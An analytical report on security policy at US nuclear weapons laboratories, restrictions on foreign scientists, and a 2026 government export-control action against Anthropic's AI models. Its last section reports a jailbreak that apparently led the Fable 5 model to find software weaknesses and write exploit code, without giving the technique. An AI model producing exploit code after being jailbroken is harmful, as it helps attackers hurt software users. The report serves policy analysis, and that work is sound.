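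Gusterson's main example was storage. Los Alamos required scientists to return removable disks to a central repository, although they worked on several mesas spread over a large area. Livermore had no such rule and had moved much of its classified data to a secure network. Los Alamos's response partly supports his argument. The lab had more than 80,000 classified disks and drives in late 2003, and it cut the number by moving data to secure networks.

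But distance does not explain the two best-known incidents. The hard drives lost in 2000 were found in the same division as their vault, and the disks reported missing in 2004 had never existed. Part of the 2004 failure was organizational, since bookkeeping errors are likely when a laboratory tracks tens of thousands of items, but someone also chose to sign for an inventory that nobody had taken.

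The safety record also supports the reformers. The injured student had no eye protection, and people tried to conceal the circumstances. In June 2005, after the shutdown had ended, two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids. One of them went to the hospital but did not tell managers for seven weeks. Laboratory officials told GAO that many employees had long considered safety precautions cumbersome and unnecessary. This suggests a problem with the laboratory's culture, but also that ten months of disruption had not fixed it.

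Gusterson wrote that removing floppy drives from the computers had closed the gap Lee used to copy weapon codes, but other security breaches continued. In 2006, the year the contract changed hands, a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from Los Alamos. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) described this as the latest in a series of serious incidents over almost a decade. Critics could reasonably cite these incidents as evidence that the laboratory's weaknesses were real, but the incidents also count against the reforms, which had not stopped them.

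For the third phase, Gusterson relied partly on publication counts, citing a newspaper report that Livermore's peer-reviewed articles fell from 1,400 in 2005 to about 800 in 2010. The laboratory's own figures, which the National Research Council reprinted, show a smaller fall, from 1,296 to 910, or about 30 percent. The workforce shrank by about 22 percent, which probably explains much of the fall, although Livermore had tried to protect scientists' jobs by cutting support staff. At Los Alamos, the number of publications fell from 1,928 in 2007 to 1,743 in 2009, then rose to 2,079 in fiscal 2011, the most since 2006. These counts seem inconsistent with a steady decline in research there, though they are weak evidence about morale or the quality of the papers.

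Gusterson is most convincing about the shutdown, which stopped hundreds of low-risk activities because of one accident and two disks that never existed. His view that critics mostly invented the laboratory's culture is less convincing.

### What the National Academies found

Congress asked the National Academies to review the three weapons laboratories, partly out of concern that the quality of their science was slipping. The first of two National Research Council committees studied management and reported in February 2012 that the relationship between the NNSA and its laboratories was "broken" badly enough to threaten the quality of their work. Past failures at Los Alamos had led the NNSA to supervise in ever greater detail, and the closer supervision had spread to Livermore and Sandia.

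A senior Los Alamos scientist told the committee that he needed three or four signatures to take his laptop home and five to attend a physics conference. Group leaders described filling out safety and security forms even for simple experiments. The committee thought the paperwork created a bias against experiments, which the laboratories needed to check their computer models. In one case, NNSA headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment about how to do a task.

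Less than six years after the 2006 breach, the committee recommended that officials recognize that safety and security systems had improved so much that "they no longer need special attention," and look for ways to cut their cost. The committee's task was to assess how management affected science, so its opinion is better evidence that the burden on researchers had become excessive than that security had improved.

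The committee did not think the new contractors were the root cause. Many of the worst problems also occurred at Sandia, which had kept the same contractor since 1993. The committee asked for specific examples of the fee distorting scientific decisions and received none. The three laboratory directors convinced it that they were working in the public interest, but all three were officers of the companies that earned the fees.

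Gusterson (2012), in *Weapons labs and the inconvenient truth*, accused the committee of inconsistency for dismissing complaints about the Bechtel-led consortia as anecdotes while relying on similar anecdotes to condemn the NNSA. He was right that both claims rested largely on testimony. The committee heard from 38 employees at Los Alamos, 42 at Livermore and 20 at Sandia. But the comparison with Sandia gives the committee a reason for blaming the NNSA that does not depend on how many people complained about the agency or the contractors. The new contractors could still have made matters worse at Los Alamos and Livermore.

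The evidence on staffing was more encouraging than the complaints suggested. A Los Alamos scientist put attrition at about 4 percent a year, the traditional rate at the weapons laboratories before the scandals. Livermore's peaked at about 5 percent after the layoffs. The postdoctoral program at Los Alamos was the largest it had ever been. But a Livermore manager who recruited computing specialists said that 80 percent accepted his offers, down from 98 percent, and the committee suspected that the recession was keeping people in their jobs. The National Academies' *Report 4 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2020) later found staff under stress and the bureaucracy still too burdensome.

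The second committee examined the science itself, and its report, the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), covered weapons design, the engineering and aging of weapons, the underlying science, and computer modeling. According to the academies' announcement, *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013), the committee called these capabilities "healthy and vibrant" and found no quality problems that would prevent the laboratories from certifying the weapons. This counts against Gusterson's claim that Los Alamos had become much less able to look after the stockpile. It does not rule out some decline from a higher standard, since the committee judged the laboratories as they were in 2013.

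The committee also warned that the work could deteriorate. One of its concerns was the system for controlling safety risks in experiments, which was adding costs and delays and in some cases might be limiting what scientists could test. It asked DOE and the NNSA to review that system with laboratory managers. It urged the directors to protect small experimental facilities, such as those for studying how plutonium ages, because these helped the laboratories attract and keep staff.

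## New limits on foreign scientists, 2018 to 2026

For more than twenty years after the 1999–2000 moratorium, scientists from China or Russia could do unclassified work at the weapons laboratories if they passed a background check. China became a much more important scientific partner in that time. In Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025), Caroline Wagner, who studies research cooperation at Ohio State University, put China's share of American international collaborations at 2 to 3 percent in the early 2000s and 20 to 25 percent by the early 2020s.

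In 1999 American officials feared that China was stealing warhead designs. By 2018 they were at least as concerned about unclassified research in fields such as supercomputing, and about scientists who worked for both countries at once or took their skills to China. DOE's first new rule therefore covered outside jobs held by scientists of any nationality. In 2024 Congress went back to restricting people by citizenship.

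### The ban on talent programs

The Chinese government set up the Thousand Talents Program to recruit people with access to foreign technology or knowledge of it. Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science from 2017 to 2021, told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that when he took the job, he discovered that DOE policy allowed laboratory researchers to work for China at the same time (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). He said his staff found many people doing so, and that at one laboratory this included joint nuclear weapons work. He gave no names or figures. Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that senators could not properly respond to some of the testimony in public.

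On February 1, 2019, DOE's deputy secretary, Dan Brouillette, told staff that they could no longer take part in foreign recruitment programs. His memo said that the programs helped foreign governments obtain technology without authorization, according to *U.S. Energy Department warns staff to avoid foreign recruitment programs* (Gardner, 2019). A formal order, *DOE O 486.1* (Department of Energy, 2019), followed on June 7. It extended the ban to the contractors who run the laboratories and required the department's intelligence office to keep a list of banned programs. DOE employees had to inform a supervisor and an ethics official before discussing an offer. Berkeley Lab's *Foreign Government talent Recruitment Programs* lists the countries concerned as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A 2020 revision, *DOE O 486.1A* (Department of Energy, 2020), gave employees 30 days to leave a program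 that the ethics official judged unlawful, and barred them from filing a grievance against the decision.

The best-known case at the weapons laboratories is that of Los Alamos scientist Turab Lookman. In June 2018 he told a counterintelligence investigator that the Thousand Talents Program had not recruited him and that he had not applied to it. In his plea agreement, quoted by the Department of Justice (2020), he admitted that he had applied and been accepted, for pay. He faced up to five years in prison, but in September 2020 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation and a $75,000 fine, and barred him from leaving New Mexico during his probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation*.

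Brouillette announced the ban almost four months before a grand jury indicted Lookman, so the indictment can't have been the original reason for it, although *DOE Deputy Orders No More Participation in Foreign Talent Programs* (Leone, 2019) presented the June order as following the indictment. The original reason may have been what investigators learned about Lookman in 2018.

Lookman pleaded guilty to lying, and his plea did not involve passing information to anyone. Still, the case shows why DOE wanted the order. Before 2019, a scientist who joined a Chinese program broke DOE rules only if he lied about it, but the order made membership itself a violation. It also covered American citizens, whom the 1999 moratorium had not covered. Its weakness is that it relies on scientists to report themselves.

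### The China Initiative

The Justice Department listed Lookman's case under its China Initiative, according to APA Justice's *Legal Docket by CourtListener*. Attorney General Jeff Sessions had started the program in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Prosecutors soon also used it against university researchers, often for omitting Chinese funding or positions from grant forms.

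In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT and a naturalized citizen, with hiding Chinese ties when he applied for a DOE grant. They dropped the case a year later, after learning from DOE officials that the department had not required him to disclose those ties.

Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao (2021) examined the whole program for *MIT Technology Review* and identified 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of them. Many defendants were abroad, where American courts could not try them, and other cases were still pending, so the low conviction rate is partly misleading. A program aimed at the Chinese government would be likely to charge many people with ties to China, so the ethnic share does not prove bias. The more damaging finding was that only a quarter of the cases included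 a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against the conduct the program was supposed to stop.

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that they did. Prosecutors could still bring such cases individually. Cole Donovan later worked on research security at the White House. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026), he wrote that the government had struggled to prove in court that scientists who hid foreign ties were spying, and that Beijing had used the failed prosecutions to divide Asian Americans and academics from the government.

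### Strider's count of Los Alamos scientists

In September 2022, seven months after the initiative ended, Strider Technologies published *The Los Alamos Club*. Strider sells companies intelligence about foreign recruitment and technology theft, so it profits when customers take the threat seriously. Its analysts used public documents to identify at least 162 people who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to work in China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and Chinese talent programs had recruited 13 of those. At least one had held a Q clearance. Some of the returning scientists worked on technology for hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground and quieter submarines.

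Strider used publicly available information, so the true number is probably higher. But 162 people in 34 years is about five a year, from a laboratory that had 459 foreign nationals in technical positions in 1999. Without the total number of Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos, nobody can say whether an unusual share went home. Of the 162, 147 had held temporary positions, such as postdoctoral fellowships, and going home afterward is an ordinary career move. Strider did not show that any of the 162 took classified information.

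The count is better evidence that experience at Los Alamos was useful to China's military research. Senator Mike Lee, the Utah Republican who chaired the February 2025 hearing, opened it by saying that former DOE researchers were helping China build the same three kinds of weapon.

### The bar at the weapons laboratories

In 2018 Congress was still considering how to screen foreign visitors better, not how to exclude them. That August it ordered a two-year trial in which DOE would run its own background reviews alongside those of the FBI and the intelligence agencies and compare their speed and effectiveness.

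In June 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would have barred Chinese and Russian citizens without permanent US residence from all of DOE's national laboratories unless they had a waiver (Ambrose, 2024, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing*). Congress instead put a narrower bar, covering only the three weapons laboratories and some related sites, into the defense act for fiscal 2025, which became law on December 23, 2024. The act also updated the screening of foreign visitors at all 17 laboratories, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024).

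Congress wrote the new bar into the same section of law that it had passed in October 1999, as the legislative history in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* shows. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. § 6222*. The two measures differ in important ways:

| | Moratorium of 1999 | Bar in force since April 15, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
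| Who | Citizens of every country on DOE's sensitive countries list | Citizens or agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| How long | Until officials certified new controls, which took almost a year | No end date |
| Where | All non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories | Non-public areas that support the NNSA's work at those laboratories, at weapons plants and at naval reactor sites |
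| People already there | Exempt if they had passed a background review | Not exempt unless they are US citizens or permanent residents |
| Notice to Congress of a waiver | In the month after DOE granted it | At least 30 days before the person enters |

To grant a waiver, the energy secretary must consult other agencies and certify that admitting the person serves national security and that the person will see no classified data. The background review must also have found no unreported link to the military or intelligence services of one of the four countries. International nuclear inspectors are exempt, as are people taking part in exchanges under treaties against the spread of weapons. Citizens of other sensitive countries, such as India, can still enter after a background review.

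Congress's explanatory statement allows DOE to apply the bar only to the part of a shared site that supports weapons work. One such site is Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which uses giant lasers for both weapons research and basic science.

The bar on visitors from the four countries had been in force for eight months by December 2025, when The Washington Times (2025) described it as a new measure in the defense act for fiscal 2026. The act moved the bar to another title of the code. It also kept the exemption for international inspectors, although the newspaper said the restrictions covered them.

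### The campaign to extend it

Lee's committee met in February 2025, before the bar took effect, to consider a wider one. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said that about 40,000 foreign nationals had received access to DOE laboratories in a year, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia. He objected that those countries let no Americans into comparable sites. He said laboratory directors had been told for years that Congress would fix the problem if they did not.

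Dabbar wanted DOE to ban interactions with China by default, with waivers from top officials. The orders he had left in place required officials to approve each interaction, and he believed that his successors had passed much of that authority down to the laboratories. He also wanted the bar at the weapons laboratories extended to all the others.

The other two witnesses agreed about the threat but were more cautious about restricting foreign researchers. Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, said that China used scientists and students to collect technology and could put intense pressure on its citizens abroad. She proposed a fast lane for foreign researchers who accepted clear rules in advance, and warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would help China. Geraldine Richmond, who had held Dabbar's science portfolio under President Biden, defended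 DOE's "risk matrix," which sets controls according to how sensitive each technology is. Heinrich wanted DOE to explain how it was applying the new law before Congress wrote another. He added that the administration had just laid off 1,800 DOE employees, some with high clearances, and that people in financial distress are the easiest to recruit.

In January 2026 Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to exclude Chinese nationals from every laboratory. They were worried about the Genesis Mission, a large government program to develop AI that draws on the laboratories. Their letter, reported by The Washington Times (2026), said that DOE had approved access for as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years, not counting permanent residents. In June Cotton and Lee wrote again with DOE's figures for fiscal 2025, which appear in the Office of Senator Mike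 Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026):

| Chinese nationals at DOE laboratories, fiscal 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Short-term visits | 1,900 |
| Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| Employees | 2,100 |
| Uses of shared research facilities, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 |

The first two rows add up to 3,200, so the January figure may have counted visitors and assignees but not employees. The last row counts uses, so a scientist who logs in many times is counted many times. The totals cover all 17 laboratories, most of which do little or no weapons work, and don't show how many people were near anything sensitive. They are hard to compare with Cotton's earlier figure of 8,000, which included Russians and may have counted remote access differently. The figures show that the 2024 bar left most of the Chinese presence at DOE laboratories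 in place.

Cotton and Lee's proposed remedy is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025. It would bar visitors and assignees from the four countries and Cuba at all 17 laboratories. In June 2026 Lee's office blamed Democrats on his committee for holding it up. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina sponsored a House version, described in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), that would revoke existing access. The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

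The annual defense act is the obvious route for a wider ban, since Congress used it in 1999 and 2024. The House passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. In mid-October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a version that had so far passed only a Senate committee.

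In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, said it would bar the researchers it funds from working with organizations on the government's restricted lists, starting in fiscal 2027 (Hsiao 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). Many of those organizations are Chinese, but the rule depends on whom a scientist works with, not on the scientist's citizenship.

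### Effects on scientists

The only public count of people affected by the bar at the weapons laboratories comes from Livermore. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about 60 non-citizens, most of them Chinese, lost access to the site and moved to a building outside it. One of them, a physicist who had been there for several years, told Physics Today that some colleagues could not continue their experiments because their equipment was inside the site. The physicist could still run simulations and analyze data, but felt isolated and was thinking about other jobs. All three laboratories declined to tell the magazine how many people the law affected or what their absence did to research.

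Sixty people is a small part of a laboratory with thousands of employees, and the bar's effect on recruitment would take longer to appear. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, expected it to take years to understand the damage. He did not think the waivers would help, saying "the way the government works, that never happens." Hecker has long favored scientific exchange, including with Russia's weapons laboratories, but he knows better than most people how a weapons laboratory manages its risks.

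Researchers have studied university scientists much more closely than those at the national laboratories. In 2021 Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 American universities with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization. About half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with about 12 percent of the others. The difference is good evidence that the fear was not general among academics.

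*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those with experience of federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, helped organize the survey, and people who were worried may have been more likely to respond. Those who had thought about leaving may also never do so.

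The same team therefore used the addresses on scientists' publications to see who had actually moved. Nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left the country between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and most of those who left in the later years went to China. The rise coincided with the China Initiative, but the pandemic began in the same period, and China was offering better laboratories and salaries each year. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States had also grown, which alone would have increased departures.

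Figures for new graduates show much less change. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026) reports that 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85 to 95 percent had stayed at least five years. Simon wrote for the Quincy Institute, which opposes confrontation with China, but the figures come from the National Science Foundation. They suggest that the China Initiative did not cause a mass departure of young scientists, though it may have had more effect on established ones, whom prosecutors had targeted and who had offers from Chinese universities. No comparable figures cover the period since the bar took effect.

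Some of the harm came from scientists who did not move but became wary of contact with China. A Chinese-born physics professor told Physics Today of no longer publishing with former students who had gone back to China. Peter Littlewood, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, said that DOE never told him to stop visiting China but asked so many questions about each trip that he got the message. One American scientist who is not Chinese had stopped answering e-mail from China. These accounts show that such caution had spread well beyond the people the rules covered, but not how common it was.

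### Is the threat better documented than in 1999?

Supporters of the new limits have stronger public evidence than their predecessors. In 1999 the National Academies' committee knew of no espionage study that had traced lost secrets to foreign visitors. By 2022 a Los Alamos scientist who had secretly joined a Chinese program had pleaded guilty, and a public list named former colleagues doing research for China's military. China had also passed laws requiring its citizens to help its intelligence services, so even an honest visitor could pose a risk. Cotton and Lee relied heavily on these laws.

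Most of this evidence concerns recruitment, though, and very little of it shows theft at a laboratory. The laws establish what Beijing can demand, but not how often it does so. They also apply to Chinese citizens with permanent US residence, whom the 2024 bar exempts, so the exemption is inconsistent with the reasoning of the bar's supporters. Some stronger evidence may be secret. Dabbar referred to a classified study of laboratory security by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

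The main objection to the limits is that most foreign scientists at the laboratories do research that anyone can read once published. Donovan wrote that it makes no sense to leave information public and expect to keep it from the Chinese government. He wanted officials to classify information whose release would harm national security and leave the rest unrestricted, much as the National Academies had advised in 1999. DOE, unlike the National Science Foundation, already has the power to classify research.

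This reply is convincing about results but weaker about skills. Someone who reads a paper on turbulence does not learn how to run the experiment. A visitor also learns what has failed, who is working on what, and which colleagues might be open to an offer. China paid to recruit people from Los Alamos even though it could already read their papers, which suggests that the people were more valuable than the papers.

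But if China wants skills, sending skilled people home could help it. Donovan cites Qian Xuesen, a founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, whom the government detained in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies and then deported. Qian went on to build China's missile program. He was exceptionally able, and most of the scientists whom Livermore moved off its site are unlikely to matter as much. The argument is also stronger against removing existing staff than against refusing new visitors, who have not yet learned anything at the labs. Congress spared existing staff in 1999 but not in 2024.

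## Government security demands on AI developers, 2024 to 2026

DOE can bar a foreign scientist from a weapons laboratory because the government owns the site. The government does not own frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and for years it left their security mostly to them. A thief would mainly want a developer's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the research and computing behind it.

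### Early calls for a lockdown

Two publications in 2024 called for the government to intervene in AI development. In March, Gladstone AI, a small consultancy that the State Department had hired to study the dangers of advanced AI, recommended that Congress create an agency to license the training of the most powerful models. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring, argued in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that ordinary start-up security would not stop China's intelligence services. He wanted researchers to be strictly vetted, to work in rooms built for classified material, and to train models on computers cut off from the internet. He did not think a company could do this without the government's help.

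Congress did not create the agency. When the government did impose a licensing requirement two years later, it used a law about exports.

### RAND's four approaches

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, compared the options in 2025. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They found that these systems needed an authority with enough staff and money, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied. They then sketched four approaches for AI and rated each:

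| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress passes a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department inspects developers, tests their defenses and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers must meet security standards to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
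| Industry certification | A consortium of companies sets standards, and outside auditors check its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, and the government shares intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the team's judgments, not measurements. No approach in the table combines high security with a low burden, and the team expected only mandatory standards to offer much chance of stopping a foreign state. The team thought the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous officials believe the models could become. RAND paid for the study partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, though RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings.

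All four approaches concern how well a company guards its technology. The first demand Washington enforced against a developer fitted none of them, because it concerned the citizenship of the people who could use the technology.

### An offer of help

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine certain new models up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI. The article contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI office can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

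Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It gave the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The help could include intelligence about threats, mock attacks on the companies' systems, better security for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting." Companies had reason to want help with vetting, because employers cannot search intelligence agencies' files for an applicant's name.

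The offer closely resembled RAND's fourth approach, which included opening the government's vetting and mock-attack programs to AI developers. The memorandum's one threat was Trump's instruction to agencies to end contracts, where the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies was that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system that the military depended on.

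According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, citing The Information, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June order.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was already on bad terms with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In April, Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public, according to Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). On June 9, it introduced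 two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards against misuse, was released to the public.

On June 12 officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two AI models, citing an unspecified "national security threat," according to a source who spoke to Axios and was cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a license from his department to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The rule covered foreign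 nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but the legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. It also cut off access for its own foreign employees. Its other models stayed online.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. It led Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

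Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code for exploiting the weakness. Anthropic had a large financial stake in the dispute, but rival companies and the government could repeat this test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

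Semafor reported that the White House was also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos, and later that US officials thought Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would explain a rule based on nationality much better than the jailbreak does. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one can, and Lutnick's rule, applied literally, would have left Fable 5 available to Americans with the flaw unfixed. But concern about one foreign partner does not explain why the rule covered every foreign national, including employees who had helped build the model.

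Some of the people involved told Axios that personality clashes and a government struggling to keep up had led officials to use "a blunt instrument" (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed it because the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments do review ordinary license applications. Someone at Defense or Energy, which have long experience with foreign researchers, might have asked what would happen to the company's staff.

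### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular transaction. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to another Just Security article. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its 2018 power over emerging technologies in this way.

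Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. The rule had already made staff at the national laboratories wary of international work. If an American engineer shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to China, and the engineer needs a license if shipping the design there would require one. The rule also covers source code and has applied to defense contractors, chip companies and universities for decades.

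It is doubtful whether the deemed export rule applies to a person typing questions into an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and that users see only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also said in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not by itself count as a release.

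The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed export rules do not cover a program's object code, the machine-readable version, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The law review essay argues that distillation, which is also difficult, should not count as a release either.

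*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* raises a different possibility, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. On that view, a model that explains how to build a restricted weapon component releases controlled technology, whoever owns the weights. This theory would require the department to examine particular answers, but Lutnick's controls covered both models in full.

The order is less legally doubtful as applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. The law review essay accepts that giving an employee the weights is probably a release of technology. An order covering only foreign employees who could handle the weights would therefore have stood on firmer legal ground than the one Lutnick sent. It would have had little effect on customers but could still have disrupted research.

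In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), critics wrote that the department's new use of its powers raised important questions for the whole AI industry. Five days later, Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government. The department withdrew the controls before any court had settled the matter.

### How the controls ended

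Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, and the government lifted its controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies without a license. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, saying that his department had evaluated the risks the models "now presented," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

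By then Anthropic had made concessions, which it listed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With the government's help, it had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. It promised the government early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside the government's testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and a large amount of computing power for official research. The company said that some of this continued existing work, and that government testers had found both its old and new safeguards extremely strong. If so, the case for having blocked Fable 5 looks weaker, but Anthropic is the only source for the testers' view.

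A defender of the letter could say that it worked, because within three weeks of identifying a risk, the government had a fix and a promise of closer cooperation from a company it distrusted. The letter also influenced other developers. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on June 26 only to a short list of government-approved partners because Washington had asked it to limit the release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

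Members of both parties objected to the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Martijn Rasser argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the government should have options between inaction and a shutdown. He counted 18 days in which two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process that applied to everyone.

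### Effects on research

Foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to the company's best released models for two weeks, though they could still use its older ones. In its June statements, the company did not say how many people this affected or what work stopped. The interruption was much shorter than the moratorium at the weapons laboratories, which lasted almost a year, and too short to show up in hiring figures even if companies published them.

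Most accounts are therefore predictions, many of them from people who wanted the controls lifted. Albergotti wrote on the first night that if the government applied the same rule to every developer, building frontier models might become unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners worked on them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quoted a warning that a blunt restriction could "fracture teams" and push people toward less visible workarounds. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears of a wider crackdown on foreign talent. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued to the government that staying ahead depended on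 hiring the best people from anywhere.

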